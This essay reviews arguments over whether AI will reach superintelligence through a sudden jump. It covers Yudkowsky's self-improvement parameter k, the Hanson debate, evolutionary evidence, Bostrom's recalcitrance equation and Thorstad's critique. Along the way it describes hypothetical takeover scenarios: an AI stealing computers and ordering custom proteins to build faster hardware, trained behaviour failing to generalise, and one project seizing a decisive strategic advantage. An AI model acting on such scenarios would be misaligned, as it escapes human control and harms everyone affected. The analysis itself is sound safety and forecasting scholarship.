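1. Improving intelligence does not become steeply harder around the human level, because human evolution shows no sign of slowing down there.
2. Humans have never been able to reinvest their gains in better brains, but an AI could rewrite its own methods or move to more hardware.
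3. Much of this improvement needs only new software or computers that already exist, so each round could be short.
4. General ability may depend on a few insights, so a system could acquire a great deal of it at once.
5. Improvements made inside one project may not spread to others, so its lead could grow until nobody could catch up.

High returns on intelligence and short rounds of improvement would make progress fast, but AI would still pass through each intermediate level of ability. The case for a jump therefore depends mainly on the claim that a few insights are enough to produce general ability.

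### Hanson's self-improving company

The debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) began in November 2008, when Hanson asked his readers to picture themselves as venture capitalists looking at the business plan of an imaginary company called UberTool. The company would use a set of tools to improve one another, keep the main improvements secret, and continue until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He thought that tools often improve one another in this way but that the improvements usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such episodes in human history had been big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

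The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

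Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Engelbart's team had better tools each year but used them with the same brains. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would build up more of an advantage than human teams with tools. Five years later, Yudkowsky tried to make the idea more precise with a number borrowed from nuclear engineering.

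### The fission pile and the meaning of k

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the Chicago pile, which the physicist Enrico Fermi built with his team. Adding uranium bricks raised k, and rods that absorbed neutrons held it down. On 2 December 1942, the team pulled one rod out in stages. After each early pull, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. After the last pull, it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

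At that point k was 1.0006. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been only 0.9946. The reaction could therefore grow only as these delayed neutrons arrived. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. The value of k determines whether a reaction sustains itself, but its speed also depends on how long each generation takes.

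For intelligence, k is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement yields. Yudkowsky says he uses the nuclear pile only as a simple example of a process that feeds on itself, not as evidence that minds behave like uranium. He describes three cases.

If k is below 1, the outcome is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for this case is that many problems need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance, so improvement grows only as the logarithm of the work put in. For example, 1,000 units of work would yield an improvement of 6.908 (the natural logarithm of 1,000). Adding that improvement to the original work would raise the yield to 6.915, and repeating the step would not change that figure to three decimal places. In such a world, engineers might build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve little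 more than one, and employing people would be cheaper.

If k is slightly above 1, the outcome is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as people reinvested their discoveries in making more. AI would gradually join this process and raise the growth rate. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson had not confirmed this description of his view.

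The "intelligence explosion" requires k to be far above 1 and the rounds to be short. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI rewrites its own software and rents or steals more computers. Once it can predict how proteins fold, it orders custom proteins from laboratories that deliver in as little as three days, and uses them to build molecular machinery and then much faster processors. It does all this without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

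Short rounds matter because gains compound. Yudkowsky points out that an investment that returns 100 times the stake in a year is far worse than one that returns 1.001 times the stake in an hour, if the investor can keep reinvesting. The hourly investment would grow about 6,300-fold over the year.

### Ten rounds of reinvestment

Suppose engineers give a system one unit of improvement, and the system uses each round's new improvement to produce the next. If k stays constant, ten rounds look like this:

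| | k = 0.8 | k = 1.0 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New improvement in round 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| New improvement in round 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.49 |
| New improvement in round 10 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 6.19 |
| Total after round 10, including the first unit | 4.57 | 11.00 | 32.15 |

If k is 0.8, the total never passes 5 units. If k is 1.0, the total rises by the same amount each round, and if k is 1.2, each gain is 20% larger than the one before.

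The table doesn't show how long this takes, which depends on the length of a round. Ten rounds would take ten days if each were a day of rewriting code, and ten years if each were a year-long training run. With yearly rounds, a k of 1.2 would make the annual gain double about every four years, which is too slow to call an explosion. Yudkowsky also left the duration open, writing that an AI might spend years, months, days or seconds improving itself before it became superintelligent.

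The step from a k just below 1 to one just above it can also matter less than it seems to. In his 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that AI that is mediocre at improving itself must come well before AI that is great at it, saying that there is a huge gap in behaviour between a k of 0.999 and one of 1.001. In the long run there is, because total improvement levels off at 1,000 units with the lower k and grows without limit with the higher one. But after ten rounds, the new improvement per round is 0.99 units with the lower k and 1.01 with the higher one. At a k of 1.001, the improvement per round takes 693 rounds to double, which is under twelve hours if a round takes a minute and about 58 years if it takes a month.

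Fermi's pile also gave warning signs before it reached the threshold, and AI research might do the same. Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of improvement every round, and each unit lets AI add k more in the next round. Total progress then settles at 1/(1 − k) units per round, which is 2 units when k is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. If k rose gradually, people would see research become several times faster while it still depended on them. Those signs could still be easy to misread. Yudkowsky notes that Fermi understood the pile's physics well enough to know in advance roughly when it would become self-sustaining, and that nobody has a comparable understanding of thinking machines.

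The warning would be much shorter if a single discovery took k from 0.5 to 1.2, because research would go from twice its old pace straight to runaway growth. The feedback loop therefore produces something like a jump only if k rises suddenly past 1.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a process that feeds on itself should either run out of improvements or explode, with few cases in between, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The 2013 report calls this "bottleneck or breakthrough". The argument is fair if k is constant, but k could also drift slowly as easy improvements ran out and better systems found new ones. The mathematics does not determine whether k is constant or drifts. Yudkowsky had no direct measurements of it, and his main evidence came from human evolution.

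### What evolution suggests about returns

Yudkowsky uses dates that put about 3.2 million years between the apelike *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second stage should have taken far longer than the first. He concedes that these are just three named points in the fossil record and that nobody knows how much cleverer each species was than the one before. But he thinks brain sizes, tools and campfires suggest that intelligence rose at a steady or slightly accelerating rate.

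His second piece of evidence is the brain's energy use. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and further thinking were nearly worthless, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. Over human evolution, brains instead became both more efficient and larger, which suggests that better methods made extra brain tissue more useful. Economists call a similar pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. Yudkowsky accepts that this evidence gives only the direction of the effect. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans do, so the pressure for size seems to have eased more recently.

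A sceptic could reply that selection for intelligence became much stronger in the human line. If it became a thousand times stronger, steady progress would be consistent with sharply falling returns. Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of N individuals, and this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06% and the spread would take 87,500 generations. At 20 years per generation, that is 1.75 million years, nearly the whole time since *Homo erectus* appeared. Evolution could not have depended on gains that small, so each successful mutation must have brought a substantial benefit.

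However, the benefit was in number of descendants, which is not the same as ability. Yudkowsky mentions sexual selection as one way the two could grow out of proportion to each other. If everyone competed for the partner who seemed slightly cleverer than the rest, a tiny gain in intelligence could bring a large gain in offspring. An AI working on a hard technical problem doesn't benefit from this kind of competition.

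The evidence from evolution is also subject to selection bias. Intelligence might be extraordinarily hard to evolve, but only planets where it did evolve have anyone to study the question. Yudkowsky compares this with a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes much longer than that on average. A few get lucky and open them all, but the hardest lock will typically have taken them no longer than the others, so their times are little help in telling which was hardest. But hard steps in evolution should likewise be spread across the whole history of life, so one is unlikely to fall in the few million years from *Australopithecus* to humans. This bias therefore probably doesn't hide a great barrier just below human level.

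Yudkowsky expects engineers to have an easier time than evolution did, because they can plan. For example, large animals have no wheels, because a half-formed wheel is useless and natural selection cannot plan for the finished one. He also says he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match modern humans, because most of the brain's structure would already be in place.

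This evidence makes a limit on intelligence at or just above human level look unlikely, but it can't be used to estimate k. Evolution changed brains from outside, and the process itself hardly improved. The record therefore shows how hard it was for evolution to improve brains, but not how long an AI's rounds of reinvestment would take.

### Why the human leap may not repeat

Another version of the evolution argument is about a jump in power. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, yet only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. If a small change in brains produced such a large change in power, perhaps a small change in an AI could too.

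Christiano objected in 2018 that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology. Chimpanzees are bad at science because being good at it would hardly have helped their ancestors, so a small change could make them much better at it. Product features that nobody is working on can improve suddenly in the same way. But AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find most of the easy gains as they go.

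AI Impacts similarly argues that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and that it is unclear whether humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. If they were not, someone breeding animals for toolmaking could probably have produced humanlike but somewhat less capable ones with chimpanzee-sized brains.

In 2021 Yudkowsky answered that the human case shows what kinds of mind are possible, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced a brain that could later design nuclear plants, and this took relatively few new genes, added to an animal whose existing genes suited the life of an ape. He concluded that some small design changes must improve ability in many fields at once, and that AI researchers might come across one. He thought Christiano was treating smooth progress as the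 default and then looking for reasons to set aside the most relevant exception.

Yudkowsky's answer shows that a small change can produce a broad gain, but not that researchers looking for such gains will miss every partial version until they find the full one. Christiano's explanation and Yudkowsky's can both account for the human leap, so the leap is only weak evidence for one over the other. It should still raise a forecaster's probability of a jump in AI somewhat, because Yudkowsky's explanation makes the leap expected, while Christiano's only allows for it.

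Part of the human advantage may also come from sharing knowledge in groups. Once people could speak and write, discoveries survived the people who made them, and millions of others could build on them. AI Impacts says the argument from apes to humans would be stronger if research showed that individual humans are radically superior on particular cognitive measures, and that this superiority explains their success better than shared knowledge does.

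Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously and considers arguments on both sides. If the big gain came from being able to accumulate knowledge at all, it might be a one-time gain that no AI could repeat. But humans share knowledge very imperfectly. They cannot copy a skill from one head to another, while AIs might be able to duplicate a thousand Einsteins who could read one another's thoughts. Still, going from no sharing to a little may matter much more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing. Finally, he asks why printing would have made such a difference if humans had already gained most of the benefit from speech and writing. He doubts that such a young species has already passed all the important thresholds.

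Current AI has already received part of the one-time gain. A language model trained on an enormous body of human writing starts with much of the knowledge people have accumulated, so it cannot suddenly acquire that knowledge later. Better sharing between copies could still help, but developers can measure and improve it step by step.

### Putting gains back into the mind

Farming, science and computers made people more productive, but none gave them bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could have both, as well as better algorithms, which is why Yudkowsky applies the Lucas critique to forecasts based on human progress.

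He illustrates the difference with Moore's law, which he takes to mean that computing speed doubles every 18 months. Suppose the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes nine because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the next takes four and a half. The series adds up to 36 months, at which point speed would in theory be infinite. Yudkowsky calls this calculation naive and does not believe the numbers, but he thinks it shows that research should go much faster once researchers benefit from their own results. He later came to expect better algorithms to matter more than faster chips.

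Hanson modeled a future economy of "ems", which are copies of human brains running as software. Companies could copy skilled workers almost at will, and the economy would grow much faster. Yudkowsky objected that the model left out every improvement except having more minds. He thought faster or larger minds would be worth more than additional ones, and better-designed minds would be worth even more. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model did not mean he considered it negligible, since any model has to leave out important factors.

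Yudkowsky argues that adding more people scales badly, and cites as evidence a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team that anyone could join over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move, and Kasparov won after four months. But the team played far better than its best individual members, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Majority voting is a crude way to combine people's work, so the game is weak evidence about a well-organised group of AI researchers.

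A more serious problem is that thinking is only part of research. Yudkowsky grants that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescopes, but he replies that most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that researchers' time is usually scarcer than equipment. He also accepts that building new instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm and could slow an intelligence explosion, as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a reactor. In AI research, even a faster thinker has to wait for training runs, which can last for months. Better methods may shorten these runs or make some of them unnecessary.

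AI Impacts adds that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough for long enough to dominate the world. It asks for either a strong reason to expect unusual speed and persistence from this one, or quantitative models based on current relationships between the relevant variables. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to look closely at AI research, since this loop acts on the source of new inventions. He does not quantify the loop's speed or persistence, which would require data on AI research itself.

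### A few insights or much accumulated content

Even an enormous k could be reached gradually. The remaining argument for a jump is that general intelligence has a simple core, and that a system without that core is far less useful than one with it.

Hanson thought a mind's capability comes mostly from its content, a very large stock of knowledge and particular methods, rather than from a few design principles. One of his posts in the debate is called "I Heart Cyc", after a project that had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. On this view, Engelbart's experience is normal, because no team can discover thousands of small things at once, and those it does discover are useful before the rest are found.

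Yudkowsky accepted that a mind needs knowledge but thought that good algorithms could acquire it quickly, and that these algorithms might not have to be very sophisticated. Natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to plan or model the world, so in principle a design process can do this with very little intelligence of its own. Yudkowsky points out that an intelligence explosion therefore needs much less than Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people at every intellectual activity. His middle estimate for the explosion's starting point was well above an improved genetic algorithm, which finds designs by imitating mutation and selection, and well below a von Neumann who could think very fast and work on many things in parallel.

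He also described how this could be wrong. Mice would probably do no better than chance at improving mice. If AI is similar, human programmers will have to supply nearly all the improvements until their systems can do real computer science. AI would then progress to that point at roughly a human pace, with its developers able to watch.

AI Impacts lists several reasons to think that intelligence is simple, such as how quickly evolution found it, but notes that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. It adds that deep learning may already be the one important algorithm. In that case, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments, which normally gives continuous progress. A forecaster can therefore believe that intelligence is simple and still not expect a jump.

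Large language models are trained by a simple, general method, as Yudkowsky's side would expect, but the method works by absorbing an enormous amount of content, as Hanson's side would expect. A missing core is less plausible than it was in 2008, because these models are already valuable without human-level general ability and companies compete to improve them. Some further method, such as a much better way of learning from experience, could still improve nearly everything at once.

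### One project or the whole economy

In the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky called a takeoff "local" if one project pulls ahead of all others and "global" if the whole economy speeds up together. Which one happens depends largely on how easily improvements spread, which Yudkowsky illustrates by comparing countries with species. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, largely because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so humans kept moving further ahead.

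Hanson thought AI would be more like countries. He and Yudkowsky listed many factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. A lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if early winners gain resources for the next round. It shrinks if competitors can see one another's methods, use common standards or need one another's products. Hanson argued that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky added that AI projects might have very different designs, making improvements hard to transfer, and that a project hoping to reach a decisive prize first would have little reason to share.

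In 2013 Yudkowsky acknowledged that open-source chess programs had sped up progress because their authors shared improvements, and that this had moved him towards thinking a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable". But he still expected a local one, because with high enough returns even a small lead would be decisive. His deliberately absurd example was a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. No rival is likely to find the same trick in that time.

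A seven-day lead shows the effect with less extreme numbers. If AI ability doubles every year, on whatever scale one uses, a seven-day lead puts a project about 1% ahead of its nearest rival. If ability doubles every month, the project is about 18% ahead, and if it doubles every day, the project is 128 times as capable. The leader does not skip a level of ability in any of these cases. A fast continuous takeoff could therefore let one project dominate, provided it kept its improvements to itself and its rivals could not speed up in time. A jump would not give lasting dominance if the insight behind it leaked the next day.

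### How the argument changed after deep learning

As neural networks improved, Yudkowsky relied less on self-improvement in his argument. In a 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, he said he would now talk more generally about "capability gain", or how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. Self-improvement was only one way for a system to gain capability. It could also become much more powerful because people gave it more computation, without rewriting its own code.

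By 2021 he was suggesting that the system that triggered a takeoff might be the first to pass a k of 1, the first to make really effective use of more computation, or the first to contain a core of general ability like the one he believed humans have. He thought that systems such as GPT-3, an early large language model, had learned many shallow patterns but lacked this core. He also thought a more general prototype might appear in a laboratory before any company had turned its predecessors into major products.

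Christiano found this implausible. He argued that if the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system some years earlier could have done it in a month and would have taken off first. He expected AI to double the overall speed of AI research, then perhaps to double it again six months later and again three months after that. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the overall speed of AI research well enough for such a forecast to mean much.

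They also disagreed about the economy, partly for reasons unrelated to jumps in AI capability. Yudkowsky expected world output to grow by about 5% a year until shortly before the end, largely because regulation would prevent people from using AI to build houses or sell new medicines. Christiano's output-doubling test could then fail even if AI itself improved smoothly.

In 2022 Nate Soares renamed the argument the "sharp left turn". He expected some AI system to start generalising well beyond its training and rapidly master many fields, while the training that had made it behave as intended failed to carry over. He again compared this to humans, who can build rockets although they didn't evolve to do so, and who use contraception although evolution selected them for having children. His more important claim is that ability carries over to new situations better than good behaviour does, which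 could happen over two years of steady progress as well as in the jump that "sharp" suggests. Slower progress would give developers a chance to notice the problem in weaker systems, though not necessarily to solve it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, depends even less on a jump. Its main argument is that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding their inner workings, that the systems will end up pursuing things nobody intended, and that humanity would lose a conflict with such a superintelligence. None of these claims requires superintelligence to arrive at a particular speed. The argument does require that methods that work on weaker systems fail on one too powerful to correct. A jump would make this failure more likely by removing the chance to practise on intermediate systems, and a fast continuous takeoff could do much the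 same if each stage lasted only weeks.

The later writings therefore support concern about powerful AI more than they support a forecast of sudden emergence. A reader can accept that good behaviour may not carry over, that one project may gain a dangerous lead and that the economy may give little warning, and still think a jump unlikely. But to accept that the decisive system will have no predecessors capable enough to show people what is coming, the reader must expect a jump, or something very close to one.

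## Testing Bostrom's argument from optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's case for a rapid takeoff, in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, shares many of Yudkowsky's ideas. But while Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement each gain in intelligence makes possible, which he called k, Bostrom considers separately how much effort goes into improving a system and how hard the system is to improve.

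Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine reaches the "human baseline", roughly the general intellectual ability of one adult with the information and tools available in a developed country in 2014. It then passes the "civilization baseline", the combined ability of all humanity at that time, and ends at "strong superintelligence", which is far above that. The chapter is therefore mainly about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, and only a small part bears on whether human-level AI will emerge suddenly.

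### The equation

Bostrom calls the effort applied to improving a system, weighted by its quality, optimization power (O). He calls the system's resistance to improvement recalcitrance (R). If I is the system's intelligence, its rate of change over time is

dI/dt = O/R

If a team applies 100 units of effort a month and each point of intelligence takes 20 units, the system gains five points a month. It would gain ten if the team doubled its effort or recalcitrance halved.

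Bostrom says that the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure intelligence, optimization power and recalcitrance. It is almost a definition of recalcitrance, since anyone who knew the optimization power and the rate of progress could calculate it. Any forecast therefore has to come from further assumptions about how optimization power and recalcitrance change as the system improves.

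Optimization power has three sources: the system itself, the project building it, and any outside work the project can use. At first, people do nearly all the work. The "crossover" is the point beyond which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. From then on, any gain in the system's ability also substantially increases the effort going into the next gain.

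### Two solutions and what lies between them

Bostrom solves the equation for two cases. In the simpler one, recalcitrance is constant, the system does all the work of improving itself, and its optimization power equals its intelligence. Then dI/dt = I/R, so intelligence grows exponentially as I = A·e^(t/R), where A is the starting level, and doubles every 0.69R. If R is 26 months, intelligence doubles every 18 months and takes about 15 years to grow a thousandfold. If R is 1.44 days, it doubles every day and grows a thousandfold in ten days. Constant recalcitrance is therefore compatible with almost any speed, and Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be seconds in some scenarios.

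In his other case, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I. Before the system can help, people apply a constant effort c. This gives dI/dt = cI, which is already exponential growth, and Bostrom sets c so that intelligence doubles every 18 months. At the crossover the system's contribution equals c, and the equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I)·I

Because of the I² term, growth is now faster than exponential. Measuring t in months from the crossover, the solution is

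I/(c + I) = ½·2^(t/18)

The right-hand side reaches 1 after 18 months, but the left-hand side approaches 1 only if I grows without limit. Intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom adds that the assumption would fail as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner, and that both cases are only illustrations.

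The table below adds cases between and beyond Bostrom's two. In every row, the system does all the work of improving itself, its effort is proportional to its intelligence, and it starts at the same speed.

| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | First doubling takes | Thousandfold growth takes |
|---|---|---|
| halves | 13 months | 2.2 years |
| falls by 29% | 15 months | 4.2 years |
| stays constant | 18 months | 15 years |
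| rises by 41% | 22 months | 133 years |
| doubles | 26 months | about 2,160 years |

The top row is slower than Bostrom's own example because it leaves out the human contribution. The first doubling takes between one and a little over two years in every row, but a thousandfold gain takes anywhere from two years to 2,000 years. Someone who saw only the first doubling could easily mistake an explosion for a process that was about to stall, or the reverse. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether recalcitrance falls near human level, and for how long.

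### Why recalcitrance might be low near human level

Bostrom calls it very unsafe to assume that getting from human to superhuman ability must be harder than reaching human ability. Recalcitrance can go down as well as up. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few places are left to put them.

Bostrom suggests that a single missing discovery could be holding back human-level AI, and that AI might leap far above human level once someone makes it. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a few crucial insights, and it is the chapter's clearest route to a discontinuity. But Bostrom presents it only as a possibility and offers no evidence that such an insight is missing.

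Another possibility is a system that can solve problems with either specialised techniques or general reasoning. Suppose the specialised part performs at level 50, and the general part starts at 10 and improves by 10 a year. The system stays at 50 for four years because its general reasoning gives worse answers during that time. After that, it improves by 10 a year, although the developers are working no harder. Bostrom describes this as a plunge in recalcitrance. The improvement begins abruptly, but performance rises steadily from 50 without a jump, and anyone who tested the general part separately would have seen the change coming.

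Bostrom also borrows a point from Yudkowsky about how people perceive intelligence. A very dull person and Einstein may be close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, though they seem far apart to other humans. An AI could move slowly up this scale for decades, seeming stupid the whole time, and then cross the human range in a month. Bostrom thinks it will "almost certainly" take longer to build a machine as smart as the dull person than to improve that machine until it is much smarter than any human. If he is right, progress could be quite steady and still surprise people, because they notice only the human range, which is short.

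His other main reason is that a new system might find a stock of unused resources, which he calls an overhang. A hardware overhang exists if, when human-level software arrives, there are already enough computers to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. How much this helps depends on how much computing power the first system needs. Bostrom estimated that a program running on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while one that needed a whole supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale. Specially designed chips might add another factor of 10 to 100.

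A content overhang is a stock of knowledge that the system has not yet absorbed. Bostrom imagines an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed. Within a few weeks it masters everything in the Library of Congress, and then it knows more than any human and thinks much faster. An algorithm overhang, which he considers less likely, would consist of better methods that exist but that nobody has been able to use. He suggests neural networks as a possible past example, because researchers invented them long before computers were fast enough to run them well.

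An overhang can be used only once. The discussion in *Superintelligence 6* includes the objection that the hardware and content overhangs have probably already been used up, and that fast hardware growth helps every software project, not just AI. The objection about content is stronger now that language models absorb much of that content in training. A smaller hardware overhang may remain, because a developer that has just finished a long training run can use the same computers to run many copies of the new system at once. That could produce a burst of extra research, but it would not make each later improvement easier to find.

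Some of the chapter's best examples of falling recalcitrance also concern whole brain emulation, scanning a human brain and running it as software. The first scan would be extremely hard, but tweaking the resulting software might then be easy. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to plummet after the first scan and perhaps to rise again once engineers had made the obvious improvements. Developers of today's neural networks don't face a single obstacle like that scan, so this reason for expecting a sudden drop doesn't apply to their work.

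### Growing effort and the crossover

In Bostrom's argument, takeoff can be fast even if recalcitrance stays constant or rises moderately, as long as optimization power grows fast enough. For example, if each doubling of a system's intelligence made it four times as productive a researcher, its intelligence would grow exponentially even if recalcitrance also doubled each time.

Bostrom expects effort to grow in two phases. In the first, a human-level system shows such promise that investors, engineers and rival powers pour resources into improving it. The increase could be especially large if the breakthrough is unexpected and a small research project becomes the focus of a global effort. But if the richest laboratories in a huge industry build the first such system, as Christiano expected, much of that effort will already be in place. Bostrom himself mentions the possibility of a large project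 with costly supercomputers that nobody can cheaply scale up.

The second phase begins at the crossover, when the system starts doing most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom notes that this may not be a sharp point, because the system may come to outperform its developers at more and more of the tasks involved. Even in his explosive example, growth speeds up smoothly through the crossover, as the system's share of the effort goes from just under half to just over half.

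*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide, calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and presents it as unconvincing, but invites readers to say what the reconstruction missed. The weak step seems to be the move from the claim that effort will grow, which is likely, to the claim that it will outpace any change in recalcitrance, which Bostrom supports mostly by describing what could happen.

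### How confident Bostrom was

Bostrom accepts that a fast or moderate takeoff has no precedent. The agricultural revolution took millennia and the industrial revolution decades to centuries, so he puts the base rate for such rapid change at zero. He nevertheless calls a slow takeoff "improbable" and writes that if a takeoff occurs, "it will likely be explosive". By the end of the chapter he is a little more cautious, saying that the shape of recalcitrance is not yet well understood, that a fast or medium takeoff "looks more likely", and that a slow one cannot be excluded.

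Bostrom gives no percentage and does not say how likely a fast takeoff is compared with a moderate one. This matters because his "moderate" takeoff lasts months or years, while his "fast" one lasts minutes to days. A forecaster who expects three years of steep, unbroken progress from human-level AI to superintelligence and one who expects the transition to take a weekend would both agree with his conclusion. The chapter provides some support for a fast continuous takeoff, but it gives a forecaster who starts with a 5% chance of a jump little reason to raise that estimate.

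### Thorstad's criticism of the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed attack on this reasoning in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it surpassed ours by several orders of magnitude. Since this is an extraordinary claim, he thinks it should start with a low probability and needs strong evidence.

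Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish are easy to catch, and the rest are harder. Replacing human researchers with AI would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it. He accepts that ideas may come easily for a while, but even a small decline in the yield of research would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

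Bottlenecks are a separate difficulty. If nine tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous but the remaining tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI, the slow part might be building chip factories or generating electricity.

Thorstad also warns against extending an accelerating curve. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations later projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Bostrom can reply that he expects his curve to flatten too, and that it only has to rise far enough first. But he needs a reason to think it will flatten above strong superintelligence rather than slightly above human level, and his equation doesn't provide one.

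Thorstad goes through Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance one by one. He finds it plausible that better hardware, more data and improved emulations would help, but sees no reason to think they would help enough, or for long enough, to cause an explosion. He points out that the Library of Congress is already part of humanity's shared knowledge and has brought only limited progress. (A single mind that had read all of it might see connections that no human reader can, though we can only guess how much this would add.) He thinks Bostrom's appeals to a missing insight and to general reasoning suddenly becoming useful restate the hope for an explosion, without evidence that either is likely.

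Thorstad's most interesting objection is to the assumption that R = 1/I, which produces infinite growth. Bostrom says that a doubling of capacity every 18 months under constant effort would roughly match Moore's law combined with better software. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since economists estimate that the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that intelligence did not grow in step with hardware, since transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

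Bostrom partly anticipated the point about effort. In an endnote he concedes that spending on chips had risen, and suggests that an 18-month doubling per unit of input is more plausible once software is included. The rise in effort also weakens his argument less than it seems to. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in 43 years, and so does the amount added each year. If effort rose 18-fold over the same period, the effort needed to add one more transistor to a chip fell by a factor of about 165,000. Recalcitrance measured in transistors therefore fell nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed.

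The point about intelligence is much more serious. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, then intelligence rose at a constant rate while effort rose 18-fold, so recalcitrance also rose 18-fold. Whether recalcitrance collapsed or climbed over this period therefore depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

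Thorstad's preferred scales are also open to question. Chess ratings are logarithmic by design. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure how good a system is at improving AI, which is the relevant scale for Bostrom's equation because that ability feeds back into the system's own development.

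Thorstad shows that Bostrom has not established falling recalcitrance, which is enough to reject the infinite curve as a forecast. But Thorstad does not show that rising difficulty will outpace growing effort, and he says little about why Bostrom expects effort to grow. He also attributes to Bostrom the view that a fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely, which is stronger than the chapter's closing words.

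### From speed to a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom cares about speed largely because a fast takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for world domination. The project could use that lead to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

Bostrom starts by comparing the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. In six races between the United States and the Soviet Union, he puts the approximate lags at 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for putting a person in space, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. If a takeoff lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. He thinks several projects would very likely go through a slow takeoff at the same time,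 and that a moderate takeoff could involve either one project or several.

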